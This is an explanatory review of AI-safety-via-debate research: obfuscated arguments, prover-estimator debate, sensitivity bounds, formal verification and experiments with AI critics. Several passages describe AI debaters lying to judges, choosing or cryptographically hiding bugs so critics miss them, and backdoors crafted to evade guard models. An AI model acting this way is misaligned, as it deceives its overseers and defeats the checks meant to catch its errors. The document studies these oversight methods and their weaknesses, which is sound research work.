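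The number of raters does not grow with the length of the argument, but it may be enormous. This number depends on a factor *K*, which limits how much small differences in human judgement can add up to change the final answer. Even when *K* is 1, the paper's formula requires the judge to draw about 20 million samples of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses other constants. The theorem shows how the number of samples grows, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many would be needed in practice.

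The method also covers plans. Alice proposes a plan and explains why each part of it would work, and the plan and explanation together are her certificate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think cases like this are arguably the most important ones for overseeing AI. To support the claim that a program has no bug, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. If she can do so in a formal language, a computer can check the proof without Bob's help.

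The difficulty is that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short, as the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. For instance, if the length of that version were the cube of the length of the system's reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

### Making Alice find Bob's mistake

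*Prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, lets Alice reveal her argument bit by bit again, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw in it. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the game, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
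3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that several are false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and so on, until they reach something the judge can check.

Alice gets a starting reward for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate. After that, she gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Before the last round, Bob makes an error if his new probabilities don't fit his earlier one. In the last round, he makes an error if the judge disagrees with him. Bob wins if neither debater can find a flaw.

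In the RSA-2048 debate, Alice claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob can now answer that each claim has about an even chance of being true, but that they can't both be true. To score, Alice would have to know which claim is false, and she doesn't. As she splits the ranges further, Bob spreads his probability over the pieces. When they reach a single number, he gives it only a tiny chance of being a factor. The judge finds that it isn't one, so Bob's error is tiny and Alice earns almost nothing.

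More generally, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can give estimates that she can't tell from the truth, on average over many questions. She therefore can't gain much by lying. The proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computing power also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

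An honest Alice needs an extra condition, called *stability*, because Bob can attack a true claim by doubting every part of it slightly. Suppose her claim requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His answer implies that her claim is certainly false, but it gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, so she earns little by exposing his error.

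A way of splitting a claim is *ρ-stable* if changing every subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. In this example ρ is 100. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice with ρ-stable arguments eventually wins back more than she has lost. If she knows only unstable ways to argue for a true claim, she can expect to lose. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

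Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues use a simpler rule that covers the same class of claims. Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

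In their example of a claim that needs the support of most published papers, Bob's chances get worse as Alice's majority shrinks. With 99 papers in all, they are:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have misdescribed if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
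| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

If the rules limit sensitivity to 4, Alice may argue from 66 papers, but she loses immediately if she argues from 55 or 50, and nobody has to open a paper to decide this.

The exact measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the ρ of stability. To compute it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 papers, he gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks a subclaim at random, with heavier ones more likely. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are false.

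Alice then has to split the chosen subclaim, and the game continues for *d* levels until the judge can check what is left. If her original claim was false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three levels, that is only 1 in 64, but playing the game 300 times raises the chance of catching her at least once above 99%. If each claim had 99 parts, a full search would cover about 970,000 final subclaims.

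This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also depends on training Bob to respond well to Alice's current strategy. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train. Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim and find a low-sensitivity split at every level.

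### The limit on black-box judging

No other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues show this with a case that favors the checking side. Bob is honest, he and the judge act as a single party, and they can see Alice's full tree of subclaims from the start. They lack only the answers at the bottom of the tree, which they have to get from the black box one at a time.

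If every split in a tree of *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, the checkers need on the order of ρ^*d* answers. With far fewer, whichever questions they tend to ask, they will probably miss some set of answers that could reverse the conclusion. If a tree has three levels and every split is as sensitive as 50 papers out of 99, the checkers need at least 100,000 answers to be right 90% of the time. This total includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so passing work from the judge to Bob does not reduce it.

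Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires no longer treating human judgement as a black box. Using the inner structure of a calculation helps a great deal when the calculation is precisely defined. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can use this structure to convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. Doing the same for human judgement would require something like reading the code that a person's judgement runs on, which Li and colleagues find implausible. They leave open whether a milder change would help.

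### Proofs without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, put the whole burden of proof on Alice and remove Bob. They object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

Their main method works for *robust* calculations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. In one version, Alice records every question and answer her calculation used. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that she can't alter it later, and proves that the record leads to her conclusion. The judge then opens random entries and asks people about them. If the calculation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the judge opens 200 entries. A record with more than 1% false answers would then fail the check about 87% of the time, and repeating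 the procedure catches more.

Barnes and Christiano had found such spot checks hopeless for a long argument with a single fatal flaw, and robustness excludes exactly those arguments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every calculation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Robustness amounts to a special case of low sensitivity, so removing the opponent does not help with claims that have high sensitivity.

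Chen and colleagues also consider a black box whose answers follow a sufficiently simple algebraic formula (a polynomial of low degree). A false record then disagrees with the formula almost everywhere, so the judge needs only one query. Their example is a database like the web, after a suitable mathematical conversion, rather than human judgement. In both settings, the judge must have a description of the procedure Alice is supposed to follow. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI system on tasks that people don't know how to do.

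### Claims with no parts to test

Suppose Alice says "this program has no bug" and gives no supporting argument. Bob has no steps to challenge, no estimates to compare and no parts to sample. If the judge can't check the claim directly, none of these methods gives any reason to believe it, so the judge can only withhold belief.

Alice's failure to support her claim that the program has no bug does not show that it has one. But a debate has to have a loser, and who carries the burden can depend on how the question is worded. If the question were whether the program *has* a bug, the debater who said "yes" would have to produce one. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate avoid this difficulty by covering only questions for which either answer, if correct, has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check. For other questions, a verdict against the claimant may mean only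 that the claimant had no usable argument.

Developers could at least notice if this happened often. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers with stable arguments. Developers would then know that training had failed overall, but not which rejected claims were true.

### True claims that lose

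If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but an honest Alice still loses by saying so. She would have to find a more stable argument, and there may not be one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that its protocol can fail to settle a question even when both debaters know the answer. The protocol has to reject true claims of this kind because it can't distinguish them from false ones with equally unstable arguments.

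Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural because people's judgements are imprecise, so one should distrust a conclusion that rests on many of them and collapses if a single one is wrong. This is reasonable for a review of scientific studies, but less so for drafting laws and contracts, the task Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to motivate their work on training models. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. "This contract contains no costly mistake" is true only if every passage is sound, so its sensitivity is as high as the number of passages.

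Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters but less well against a liar, because a lie about one passage still affects only a small share of all the answers.

Another hope is that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for claims that need precision, such as mathematical ones, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. The contract fits neither category well, since it needs precision but its meaning depends on human judgement. If the contract is short enough, Alice could still write out a justification for every passage, as in doubly-efficient debate. For a large program or a long-term plan, the full argument may be too long to write.

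### Rewarding debaters who admit ignorance

A debater who must defend "yes" or "no" has a reason to overstate what it knows. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the judge also reward debaters who admit ignorance, if they successfully argue that their ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could claim ignorance on every question.

In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Sometimes the debaters can test a claim of ignorance by playing out the situation in dispute. Suppose they have 100 moves to settle who wins a board game, and Alice says that the game will last too long to tell. Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. She has justified her claim unless he wins within 100 moves, which would refute it.

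Irving and colleagues considered this kind of failure much safer than the alternative: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But they saw a problem of balance, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance too often, but they might not notice if she answered confidently when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show it.

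A debater can also falsely claim that nobody can tell what the answer is. Suppose Alice says this about whether a program has a bug. Bob can refute her by showing a bug or proving that there is none, which may be just as hard as refuting "this program has no bug". If neither debater knows, Alice rightly wins the point. But she also wins it if she knows of a bug and Bob doesn't, unless the rules require her to disclose what she knows.

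## Whether the opponent finds a refutation that exists

When Alice wrongly says "this program has no bug", the three views disagree first about whether an equally capable Bob will find the bug. On the optimistic view he usually will, on the second he may well not, and on the third the judge should ask Alice for a proof instead of relying on Bob's search.

### What silence tells the judge

Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a bug. Bob searches the program and reports nothing. How much this should reassure the judge depends on Bob's *detection rate*, the share of such bugs he finds.

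Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs like this one have a bug. If Bob finds 80% of bugs, he exposes 240 of the faulty programs and says nothing about the other 60 or the 700 sound ones. About 8% of the 760 programs he is silent about therefore have a bug. If he finds only 5% of bugs, he is silent about 285 faulty programs and 700 sound ones, and the chance of a bug is still about 29%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a bug before the debate and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 30%, this gives:

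| Share of bugs Bob finds | Chance of a bug after he reports none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Bob would have to find about 98% of bugs to bring the chance below 1%. The calculation also assumes that he reports every bug he finds, which the rules of debate encourage.

In every row of the table, the judge sees only that the opponent offered no refutation, so a judge who doesn't know the detection rate can infer little from that.

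### Bugs chosen to escape

Developers could measure Bob's detection rate by planting bugs and counting how many he finds. Suppose they plant 500 ordinary bugs, of which he finds 475, and 100 subtle ones, of which he finds five. His overall rate is 80%. But if Alice leaves only subtle bugs, he will find just 5% of them. A judge who trusts the 80% figure will then put the chance of a bug at 8% when it is actually 29%.

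Alice is well placed to choose bugs that Bob won't find. If she is a copy of Bob, she can run the search he would run and keep a bug that it misses. She may not need to plan this, because training penalises only the false claims that Bob refutes. But training also teaches Bob to search harder, so a lot depends on which of them improves faster.

Searching again helps only if Bob's failures are due to chance. If each search has an independent 5% chance of finding the bug, 50 searches will find it 92% of the time. If he misses it because he never thinks of that kind of input, repeating the search won't help. At the extreme, Alice could use cryptography to hide a bug so that no feasible search would find it.

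### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Bob may also suspect that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured the difference between detecting a flaw and stating it. They trained language models to answer questions, to say whether an answer had a flaw, and to state the flaw. The same model did all three, so its critiques could draw on the same knowledge as its answers, much like those of an equal opponent.

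Most of the answers were summaries of some aspect of a story or article. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people with critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise answers grew faster than the difficulty did. These results are consistent with the optimistic view.

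The comparison between noticing flaws and stating them suits it less well. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One was to use the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer was flawed. The other was to use the flaws the model stated, after checking whether they were real and serious. If choosing by the yes-or-no judgements gives better answers, the model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state.

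Models were better at judging whether a summary had a flaw than at stating the flaw, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. The same was true on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which an answer must satisfy a list of conditions and a critique names one that it breaks. The models fell short there even though a simple program could find the broken condition by going down the list. On six-digit addition and a reading test, they did better at stating the flaw than at making the yes-or-no judgement.

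Saunders and colleagues suggest one way such a gap could arise. A model might guess from the writing style who wrote a summary, and know that this person tends to make mistakes, without having found a specific one. In a debate, Bob would then have good reason to suspect a mistake but couldn't point the judge to it.

### Planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team tested AI critics on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The researchers let the contractors consult an AI critic as they worked and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

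The team then compared AI critics with human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. A critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". This experiment is evidence that a model would make a better opponent than a person.

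It also shows that choosing bugs with the critic in mind makes them noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the research team. This happened even though the one-in-three rule was weak, since a bug the critic caught in two of three attempts would pass, and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. A dishonest debater would face much stronger pressure during training to find bugs that the critic misses.

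The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques included more of both real and invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones. In a debate where Bob has to name a failing input, a judge can dismiss an invented bug by running the program on that input.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models plant the bugs themselves. They took 225 programs written for competition-level problems and asked one model, the attacker, to add a backdoor to each. The attacker won if the altered program did three things:

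- It passed the original tests.
- It gave a wrong output on an input that the attacker had chosen.
- It escaped the notice of a second model, the guard, which judged it five times and went with the majority.

The attacker had up to five tries to meet the first two conditions, and the guard won if they all failed. The guard's win rate therefore includes cases where the attacker failed regardless of what the guard did, so it is not a detection rate.

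Engels and colleagues played 14 models against each other and rated each as attacker and as guard on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Guards had the advantage among weaker models, and even the best attackers won only about half their games against the weakest guards. But attackers gained much more from general ability than guards did. If the trend continued, strong attackers would overtake equally strong guards, as the second view predicts.

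Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked at all, which makes the trend less worrying. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the guard. There were exceptions, such as a ChatGPT-4o backdoor that only three guards spotted, but the stronger models of early 2025 didn't generally write subtler backdoors. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

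They also estimated that oversight would succeed 10.0% of the time for backdoors against an attacker with a general rating 400 points above the overseer's. This figure is extrapolated from fitted lines, and it concerns an overseer weaker than the attacker, whereas debate is meant to supply an equal opponent. The guard's task was easier than Bob's in one way, because the guard only had to say that a program looked suspicious, not produce the input that triggered the backdoor.

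### A critic the judge must check

A more recent experiment, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), included a judge. A model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. For comparison, the solver also argued to the judge without a critic.

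The table gives the change in the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
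| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | No clear change | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | No clear change | 67% | 53% |

Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

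In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it, and even a capable opponent isn't enough if the judge does nothing with the refutation. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether the critic's ability or the judges' failure to test its claims mattered more.

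The critics' accuracy lends some support to the optimistic view. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems could correctly say whether a solution was right 76–91% of the time, so a model can catch at least some mistakes made by an equally capable model. But when critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented an objection to a good one. Judges who used the critic were only about as accurate as the critic, and had no protection against bugs it missed.

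Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening message agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train the solvers to deceive, so the solvers' mistakes were unintentional. A solver that tried to hide its mistakes might make the critic's job harder.

### Bugs in software that people use

Planted bugs may not resemble real ones, so results on working software matter too. Models have found an impressive number of bugs there, but it is hard to turn these counts into a detection rate because nobody knows how many bugs remain.

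In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents work on proofs about functions in CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the program or corrupt memory. Millions of people had used this code without reporting these bugs, so the lack of reports did not show that the code was free of them.

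AI reviewers miss bugs too. According to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a blockchain developer proved properties of critical parts of its code and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The post is a company's account of its own successes, so it shows that a bug can exist even if a strong model doesn't report it, but not how often this happens.

Bugs that developers have already found offer a better test, since the researcher knows what there was to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) used such bugs to compare four ways of searching with language models, and the simplest worked best. Logic bugs make a program break the unwritten rules for how it should behave, often without crashing it, so they rarely produce the signals that automated tools rely on.

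### A proof in place of a search

*Formal verification* can rule out bugs without relying on Bob to find them. Someone first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Alice then writes a proof that the program meets the specification on every input it covers, and another program, the proof checker, verifies each step. The proof is a certificate. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the program has no bugs that violate the specification.

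Until recently, few people could have met this demand for an ordinary program, because the proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The starting point was a large collection of *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. A fuzz test that finds nothing is like an opponent who offers no refutation. Claude produced proofs for 239 of these tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result as a guarantee that the compiled test program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. There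 are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no search could try them all.

The proofs are far too long for a person to read. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). But the judge only has to understand the specification and trust the checker.

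Writing the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is strong evidence for the third view, because the libraries had already passed extensive automated searches. It also weakens the objection that honest claimants could never supply a proof in practice, at least for code of this size and properties of this kind.

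### What a proof leaves out

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In the game that Engels and colleagues devised, for example, a backdoor only had to produce a wrong output on one chosen input, so a program could contain one and still have a valid proof that it never crashes. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger inputs, parts of a library that the tests never call, or real machines that behave differently from the mathematical model. Likewise, a proof about the code that runs a neural network would not rule out a backdoor in the network's weights.

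Claude did go beyond crashes in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. Most software has no such standard. Python has a reference manual, but Andrews and Zhang point out that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. Their proofs are about copies of CPython's functions written in the proof language Lean, which the agents tested against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. If a copy differs from the original on an input the tests missed, the proof doesn't apply to the original on that input.

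Sometimes the specification contains almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs along with proofs. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs came with no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had confirmed properties such as that the program would finish, but hadn't confirmed that its answer would be right.

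A specification can also look sensible but be too weak. One example in the paper is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, which rejects a program unless its proof refers to a separate specification. Even then, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though the tests can't rule out others.

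Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification, but people with less at stake say similar things. Wayne (2026), who teaches and advocates the specification language TLA+, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that the language can't express some properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean quite different things.

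Bob can't dispute a valid proof, but he can attack the specification by showing the judge a bad result that it allows, such as 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. That refutation is short, and a specification of a few lines is much easier to search for flaws than a whole program. If Bob finds none, though, the judge again has to ask how often Bob would have found a flaw if there were one.

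## Whether both debaters know the same things

Bob's failure to refute a claim is informative only if he had access to the evidence against it. Suppose Alice tests a program on a customer's server, sees it crash, and tells the judge that the test went well. Bob has the code but no record of the test. He may find a bug, but that would not show what happened on the server. Because he cannot detect this lie, a judge who thought there was a 30% chance that Alice was lying should still think so after Bob says nothing.

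### How copies come to know different things

The main reason to expect Bob to know what Alice knows is that they can be the same model. Irving and colleagues point out that self-play lets both debaters use the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters, as copies, "know everything the other knows". On this assumption, Bob can predict how Alice would answer a question.

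But the same weights give the debaters only the same general knowledge. A model also relies on its context, meaning the documents, messages and results it has in front of it, and two copies can have different contexts. In practice, the debaters may also be different versions of a model. Their knowledge can therefore differ for several reasons:

- They may have different documents or tools. In *Trilemma* (2026), for example, researchers gave AI agents acting for different employees private information, such as the fact that someone was unprepared for a task, and checked whether the agents disclosed it.
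- Alice may have worked on the problem before the debate. If she spent hours writing and testing a program, she knows which tests failed, while Bob may see only the finished code.
- Alice may have made random choices that Bob can't see.
- One debater may have had more training. Irving and colleagues mention training a model against a pool of its own earlier versions, so that it doesn't forget how to catch lies, but an earlier version may know less.

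Developers can remove some of these differences by giving Bob the same documents as Alice and a full log of her work that she can't edit.

Random choices are harder to deal with. Suppose Alice has to simulate 100 coin tosses and report a typical result, but makes up 100 heads instead. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't point to a false one. Yet the chance of the whole sequence is only 1 in 2^100, and here he can win by counting the heads. Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading simulation has such a telltale sign. Developers could include the random numbers in the question, so that both debaters have them. But Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably couldn't learn to play this version, especially if small changes in the simulation have large effects.

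### Discovering a lie and refuting it

Irving and colleagues also suggest showing each debater the other's *activations* from earlier turns. These are the numbers a neural network computes internally, and they carry information about its reasoning. Alice and Bob would in effect become one agent competing against itself. Training would treat the activations as fixed inputs so that Alice doesn't learn to adjust hers to manipulate Bob.

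According to Irving and colleagues, this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob discovers a lie as soon as he recognises it himself, but to refute it he needs evidence that the judge can check, and a judge can't simply read a list of activations. If Bob says that Alice's activations show she is lying, the judge has to trust him, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true claim.

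Whether Bob can refute Alice by inspecting her activations depends on what she knows. If she has hidden a bug in a program, her activations may reveal where it is, and he can then show the judge an input that triggers it. But if she is arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, her activations won't help him find the false step, because she doesn't know which step is false either.

Irving and colleagues let debaters argue about things too large for the judge to examine, such as an enormous photograph or the whole internet, by revealing small parts of them. This works only if the debaters can't fake those parts. In the limiting case, Alice tosses a coin that is never revealed. Bob may learn from her activations that it landed tails, but he has nothing to show the judge, who has only Alice's word against his. Bob could be in the same position if Alice makes a claim about her own aims.

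### Questioning a saved copy

Bob can also test what Alice says by questioning a copy of Alice that was saved earlier in the debate, as in the iceberg example. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination. Bob's question can have up to 200 characters, and the copy doesn't know what has been said since it was saved. He can ask the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

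Barnes and Christiano explain that this leaves a liar with two options. She can settle every detail of her argument in advance, which lets Bob attack the false part, or leave details open, in which case her copies may contradict her. If a copy contradicts her current story at least half the time, ten questions have at least a 99.9% chance of producing a contradiction.

In one of their examples, Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. Part of her defense is that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, this is true, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, this is false, because the only prime in the range is 7. A saved copy of Alice has to choose a meaning before it knows which part of the argument Bob will attack. In the example, the copy excludes 5, so Bob challenges the count of two.

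A lie about a private fact may have no such weakness. Suppose Alice saw the coin land tails and says it landed heads. A copy of Alice saved at that moment has also seen tails and has the same reason to say heads, so it can give the same answer every time. Bob could question the copies separately about where the coin landed or how long it spun, but they can answer truthfully and lie only about which side was up. A copy saved before the toss wouldn't help Bob, because it wouldn't know the result.

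If Alice invents a long series of test results, the figures have to be consistent, and copies of her that make up details on the spot may contradict each other. Cross-examination is therefore more useful against invented results like these than against a single false "yes".

It also works less well when the debaters know different things. Bob decides what to ask partly by predicting the copy's answers, which he can do because he is a copy himself. When people stood in for the AI systems, Barnes and colleagues wanted them to communicate in good faith outside the debate so that their answers wouldn't keep surprising each other. They also worried that training might be unstable, because each debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though all of them are the same model.

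### Claims about confidential data

Alice could settle some disputes by handing over her private evidence, but she may have a good reason to keep it confidential. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız describe a company that wants to show a new drug molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure, a trade secret. In October 2026 they proved that, in general, debate can't verify such a claim while keeping the data hidden.

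The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones with *m* columns and 2^*m* rows, each row labelled with a different string of *m* bits. Alice claims that some row contains only zeros, and her secret is that row's label. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by giving its row's label. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. Anyone ordering a test has to name the molecule.

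With 100 columns there are about 10^30 rows, so the judge has no realistic chance of finding an all-zero row by searching. There is about a 37% chance that no such row exists. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose an honest Alice could convince the judge without giving away her row.
2. A liar could pick any row at random, pretend that all its entries were zeros, and send exactly the messages that an honest Alice would send if they were.
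3. The rest of the table is the same in both cases, so the judge can tell the liar from the honest Alice only by looking up an entry in that row.
4. To do this, the judge needs the row's label, which is the secret.

A judge who reliably catches the liar must therefore also learn the honest Alice's secret. More time doesn't help, even if the judge has enough to repeat the whole check.

Adding Bob doesn't help either. If he also knows the label, he may be dishonest and tell the judge. If he doesn't, he and the judge together are in the same position as the judge alone. The theorem still allows privacy for some claims. For example, cryptographers can prove the result of an ordinary calculation without revealing the data behind it. The difficulty arises when checking the claim requires asking an outside source, such as a laboratory or a doctor, and the question itself would reveal the secret.

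Chiesa and colleagues propose that the outside source sign its answers. The laboratory would digitally sign each test result together with the question it answers. Alice could then give the judge a cryptographic proof that she holds validly signed results that support her claim. The judge would not see the results or contact the laboratory, and would not need an opponent.

The judge now has to trust the laboratory instead of Alice, both to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key private. The laboratory also sees the secret molecule. The mathematical model assumes that repeating a test always gives the same result. If real results vary, Alice could repeat the test until the molecule passes and use only that result, unless the laboratory also records the failures.

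Signed answers would also help with the coin. If a trusted device tossed it and signed the result, the judge could ask Alice for the signed record and disbelieve her if she didn't produce it. This fits the third view, that the claimant should supply the evidence. But someone has to set up the device before the toss, and many private facts have no trusted witness.

### Experiments with hidden texts

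Many debate experiments involve private information, which is usually given to both debaters but not the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested this design in 2018 because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. Researchers could use a debater that "knows more" than the judge to imitate one that "thinks better".

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read it. Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of New York University's debate team. For comparison, they used *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Judges chose the right answer significantly more often with debate, and their confidence matched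 their accuracy more closely.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models about texts hidden from the judge also helped weaker models judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, varied the task and the difference in ability between debaters and judge. On the tasks with no hidden text, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate did not do significantly better than asking the weaker model the question directly.

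None of these hidden-text debates put Bob at a disadvantage:

| Design | Alice has the evidence | Bob has the evidence | Judge has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about a hidden text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consultancy about a hidden text | Yes | There is no Bob | No |
| Debate about a private fact | Yes | No | No |

Researchers often deliberately give both debaters the same information. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories partly because they give both debaters equal access to a fixed set of clues.

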